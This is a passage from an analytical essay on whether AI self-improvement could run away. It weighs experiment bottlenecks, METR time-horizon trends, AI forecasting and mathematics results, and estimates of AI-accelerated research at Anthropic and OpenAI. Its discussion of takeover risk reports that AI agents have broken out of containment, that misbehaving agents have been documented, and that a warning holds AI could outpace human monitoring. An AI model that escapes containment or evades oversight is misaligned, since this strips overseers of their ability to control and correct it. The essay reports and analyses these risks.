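Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Millions of AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little computing power.

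In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, efficiency gains don't allow more full-scale experiments if developers use the gains to build larger models, because the experiments grow as well. Learning from models a thousandth of the size gives a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of useful experiments. To sustain runaway self-improvement, AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

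The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, builds such continuing improvement into its models. For its 2025 takeoff forecast, it estimated how long people alone would need for each remaining step to superintelligence, then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide at that stage. The speed-up was 5-fold for an AI that matched the best programmers, 25-fold for one that matched the best AI researchers, and thousands-fold for superintelligence. A later version gives a central role to "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, so progress can speed up even if the number of experiments stays the same. The forecasters based the value of taste partly on differences between human researchers, which is a reasonable start but gives little evidence of how far a machine's taste could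 surpass the best human's.

Some improvements may also help only at larger scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the computing power of the training run. In an extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms help only up to the level that the available computing power can exploit, so progress would eventually stop if developers stopped adding chips. Real progress is less extreme, but a growth rate measured while computing power was expanding rapidly is a doubtful guide to what researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

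### The length of a training run

Training time slows each round of improvement, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. The largest models take months to train. If every generation needs a two-month training run, there can be at most six generations a year, whatever the value of r.

Forethought answers that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they might make the next run a third as long and still give the model ten times as much effective training. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, the whole series would take only three months. Developers can also improve a finished model with short additional training, better instructions or better tools.

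This makes training time more likely to delay a runaway than to prevent one. But to shorten runs, developers in the example give up a factor of three in each generation that they could have used to make the model more capable. Each round also includes testing and fixing mistakes, which may not get shorter at the same rate.

### Estimates from 2026

Most of these models treat an improvement in software as equivalent to adding researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research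 tasks that AI can perform at all.

A runaway requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to run all of them, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1, and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate is based on how quickly AI time horizons have grown. The spread of lengths among the tasks METR uses to measure those horizons implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This step is uncertain because METR chose the tasks to test AI systems, and they may not reflect how researchers spend their time.

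When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The clearer result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of them. It is also the less certain one, since published estimates of its yearly growth range from about 9% to more than threefold. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes a runaway look too likely, but it also leaves out research taste better than any human's, which might make a runaway more likely.

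Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that self-sustaining feedback would require each additional point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so research would have had to become about nine times as productive. Even the highest speed-up they considered, a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff and probably exaggerated, amounts to only 9% a point.

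The feedback was therefore probably too weak on average over that period. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger, so the average may understate its recent strength. Their result doesn't contradict Tadepalli's, which concerns the long run, as AI takes over more of the research.

They also expect growth in spurts, because AI will be better at some kinds of research than others. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Progress on that code might accelerate for a few months and then stop. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms while progressing slowly at work where success is harder to check.

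### When the supply of chips grows too

All these thresholds assume a fixed number of chips, but companies would almost certainly keep buying more. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the returns model, if AIs do all the research and r is below 1, software settles into steady growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. If r is 0.8, software would grow at four times that rate, improving 2.5^4-fold, or about 39-fold, every year. Growth would not keep accelerating, but efficiency would double more than three times as often as it does at the recent pace, which Cunningham and colleagues take to be a threefold improvement a year.

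This result again depends on how heavily research relies on experiments. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, then by the same calculation software would improve only about 2.7-fold a year. Fully automated research would then do little more than maintain the present rate of improvement.

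## How abrupt the progress of AI has been so far

Nobody has measured the returns to research well enough to say whether AI self-improvement will keep accelerating. But the scenarios of the early 2000s also differed on what people would see as AI advanced, and much of that could be checked by December 2026. Vinge and Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility of a sudden transition, and Yudkowsky thought a single project might lead it. Hanson and Christiano expected many projects to advance together, with visible effects on the economy.

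| What to observe | Sudden transition led by one project | Broad or gradual transition | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | One, out of its rivals' reach | Several, close together | Three American companies in front, Chinese ones some months behind |
| Warning | Little or none | Years | Years of public signs, though companies withhold some evidence |
| Jumps between systems | A few decisive ones | Many small ones | Mostly months' worth of progress at a time |
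| Spread of gains | One owner keeps them | Many people share them | Over a billion users, but the best models are unreleased |
| Economic effect | Small until very late | Growth speeds up first | Enormous investment, ordinary growth |
| AI's part in AI research | Minor, then decisive | Useful for years before it is excellent | Progress about twice as fast at one company, with people still in charge |

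### Rivals and warnings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and none is far ahead of the others. That could change even without a sudden advance in software. The chip industry analyst Dylan Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that Anthropic and OpenAI would soon control most of the usable computing power, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else.

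In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, the part of AI takeover that he and many colleagues found wildly implausible was a superintelligence exploding from a hacker's basement without warning. They said there would first be signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AIs solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune. Aaronson and his colleagues were right that warnings would come first, but he takes no comfort from this, because they had also said that the time to panic would be when those warnings appeared.

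The public doesn't get every warning promptly. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

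### How long a task can AI do?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of the pace of AI. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first pay skilled people to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. They then run each AI model several times on the same tasks and fit a curve to its results, which one can write as

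P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% of tasks four times as long as h.

The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The doubling rate has risen considerably. The earlier doubling times in this table come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

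| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| As reported in November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, had already put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer raise that share quickly. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

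A runaway like the one in Yudkowsky's converging series would follow a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR tested this on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better. The test doesn't cover most of the recent speed-up, so it rules out a runaway only for the earlier years.

### How large are the jumps?

Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, did look like a jump. It had a time horizon of about twelve hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In January, Cotra, who had moved to METR, had forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative.

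Going from five hours to twelve takes 1.26 doublings, or almost nine months of progress at the long-run rate, so Opus 4.6 arrived about six months early. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it might have been hardly better than its predecessor, or about two years ahead of it. November's 27 hours was close to Cotra's original 24, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

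In its study of other technologies, AI Impacts called a jump large if it equalled a century of progress at the earlier rate. No AI model could meet that standard, because at a doubling every seven months, even ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 140,000, far more than METR's tasks could detect. The absence of such a jump is therefore poor evidence that progress has been gradual. A more useful test is whether people have time to respond between one model and the next, and so far they have had months.

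Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to call one advance a leap and another a small step, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. AI capability has no such scale. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a much larger or smaller improvement than going from ten-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks.

### What the time horizon leaves out

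A 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR also times people who are new to each task, like recently hired contractors, and an employee who already knew the project would often need less time.

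The measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that in January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people at least eight hours. METR still considered any result above 16 hours unreliable until it had harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, which a systematic error in the human times could make 2.3 times too long or too short.

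Results from everyday work are much less impressive. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with companies' figures for their own work, both at 80% reliability. He extrapolated METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of early September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

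This is the best evidence against reading METR's horizons as a measure of useful work, but the 80% reliability level exaggerates the gap. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, and if more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach 80%. At 50% reliability the gap is much smaller, perhaps tenfold. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is well ahead of the other two.

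Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models have improved fastest at programming and mathematics. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to others.

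### Catching up with professional forecasters

Forecasting world events is a useful way to compare AI with people because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI programs, or bots, and professional forecasters. In June 2025 it headlined its results "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", and in October 2025 the professionals still had a "clear lead". In spring 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. A year later the gap had almost disappeared, and on questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson of Metaculus, December 2026).

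The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, shows a similar pattern. *AI forecasting in 2026* tracks the bots that Metaculus entered. Among people who answered most of the questions, a bot would have come 37th of 51 in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 that autumn and 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places.

Other comparisons put the crossing at slightly different dates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes individual AI models in May 2026 as close to the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but still far from the professionals. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that many of the institute's questions come from betting markets and that forecasters can see the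 market price. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none of the 527 had beaten that price, so a bot could look very good by copying it.

In forecasting, machines went from clearly worse than the best people to about equal in roughly a year. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the range of human ability is narrow, at least if we compare that year with the decades people had spent trying to build such machines. But the bots made no further leap after they matched the professionals. The gap was about as small in spring 2026 as in the summer, and the bots were not clearly ahead either time. There may be little room to improve on the best human forecasters, because chance decides many events and no amount of intelligence can predict them. Forecasting is therefore better evidence of how fast machines reach the human level than of how far they will go beyond it.

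### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The mathematical results look far more like a jump. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, and four days later OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps.

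Of the three, only the exponent has a numerical record that allows a test like the one AI Impacts used. Volker Strassen lowered it from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and others had reached 2.376 by 1990. Over the next 34 years it fell by about 0.004, to 2.371. The drop to 2.25 equals about a thousand years of progress at the pace since 1990, but about 15 years at the average pace since Strassen's result. Whether it counts as a large discontinuity therefore depends on the period chosen. Earlier record methods were too cumbersome to use, so a lower exponent doesn't necessarily make any computer faster.

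Progress in the AI systems themselves was much steadier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) traces their progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve minor open problems, and by October OpenAI's models had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids in 88 hours.

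Steady improvement can produce a sudden run of proofs because a proof is either complete or it isn't. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability. If that probability is 95%, the model completes the proof 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Real models can check their work and start again, but the effect is similar. Problems that had been open for decades can be solved within a few weeks of one another, even though no model was dramatically better than the one before.

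The autumn was therefore a discontinuity for mathematics, but probably not for AI. This is only partly reassuring, because if important research tasks have similar thresholds, society could change suddenly even if every technical measure improved smoothly.

The results are also mostly solutions to existing problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. In *The End of Mathematics*, written in August 2026, before the autumn proofs, the mathematician Daniel Litt described a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He offered this as a future to avoid, not as a prediction.

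### How much AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when a machine could do AI theory as researchers do. Companies now publish some figures on how close they are to this. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

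Researchers' use of AI has grown very quickly too. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of AI agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day by November. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Spending measures how much the researchers use the agents, and it can grow much faster than their research advances.

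The most direct estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.
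- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For all developers together, the figure was 1.4.
- AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but this was a guess.
- AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

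If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. This large effect goes against the idea that machines would contribute little until they crossed a threshold. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR offers more mundane explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

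Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and infers that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz rightly calls this a naive extrapolation, since a bottleneck could appear at ten times the old speed even if none is visible at twice the old speed.

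The present pace is still far from a hard takeoff. To grow a thousandfold within Vinge's 100 hours, the time horizon would have to double every ten hours, about 260 times as fast as it does now.

### Money and growth

AI has become a huge business. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and that the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, which is still less than a tenth of one percent of world output. Customers gain more than this revenue shows, however, since they pay for AI only when it is worth more to them than the price.

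World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, which is about its average since 2000. That is far too slow for the eight-year and four-year doublings that Christiano expected to see first. If output grows by 3% in 2026, it would then have to grow by about 25% a year to double over the four years from 2026 through 2029. If superintelligence arrives this decade, it will probably arrive before the economic warning that Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had predicted that there would be little warning from economic growth.

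### Two ways to read the record

On the first reading, the gradualists have been right about most things. AI came from large companies that publicly spent enormous sums, and their rivals soon caught up with each advance. Machines reached human level in different fields at different times. They surpassed professional forecasters and contest mathematicians while remaining poor at designing tests, so there may never be a single day when human-level AI arrives. Current systems have spent several years above human level in some fields and below it in others, although Yudkowsky thought a machine could not stay near that level for long.

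On the second reading, none of this tests the argument for a jump, because its main condition has not yet been met. People still choose the research directions and decide what to train. Yudkowsky expected the machine's share of the work to start small and rise in stages. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could be either the start of that process or the result of steadily improving tools.

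The readings differ most on what will happen when AI can do the rest of a researcher's job. Until the mathematical results of 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In November Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research, like proving theorems, rewards persistence and combining known ideas from different fields. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers could arguably have invented two years earlier because its main components already existed.

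The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while a new training method may need a large, expensive experiment to show that it works. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI research will speed up less than mathematics did. Patel also concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job.

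Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, is more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. They agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% matters little for what governments should do, since either chance is high enough to need a plan.

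Some of the people closest to the technology think a major change could come soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in November that as early as 2027, AI might greatly speed up the development of its successors, faster than people can learn to understand and monitor them, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times, 2026). Christiano, for years the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

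Altman went further in July, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) quotes the remark and rejects it. The remark is defensible if "singularity" means very fast technological change, but Vinge's sense of the word requires greater-than-human intelligence, which so far exists only in particular fields. Vinge's window ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. Both predictions would be roughly right on Patel's new forecast and about a decade too early on Erdil's median.
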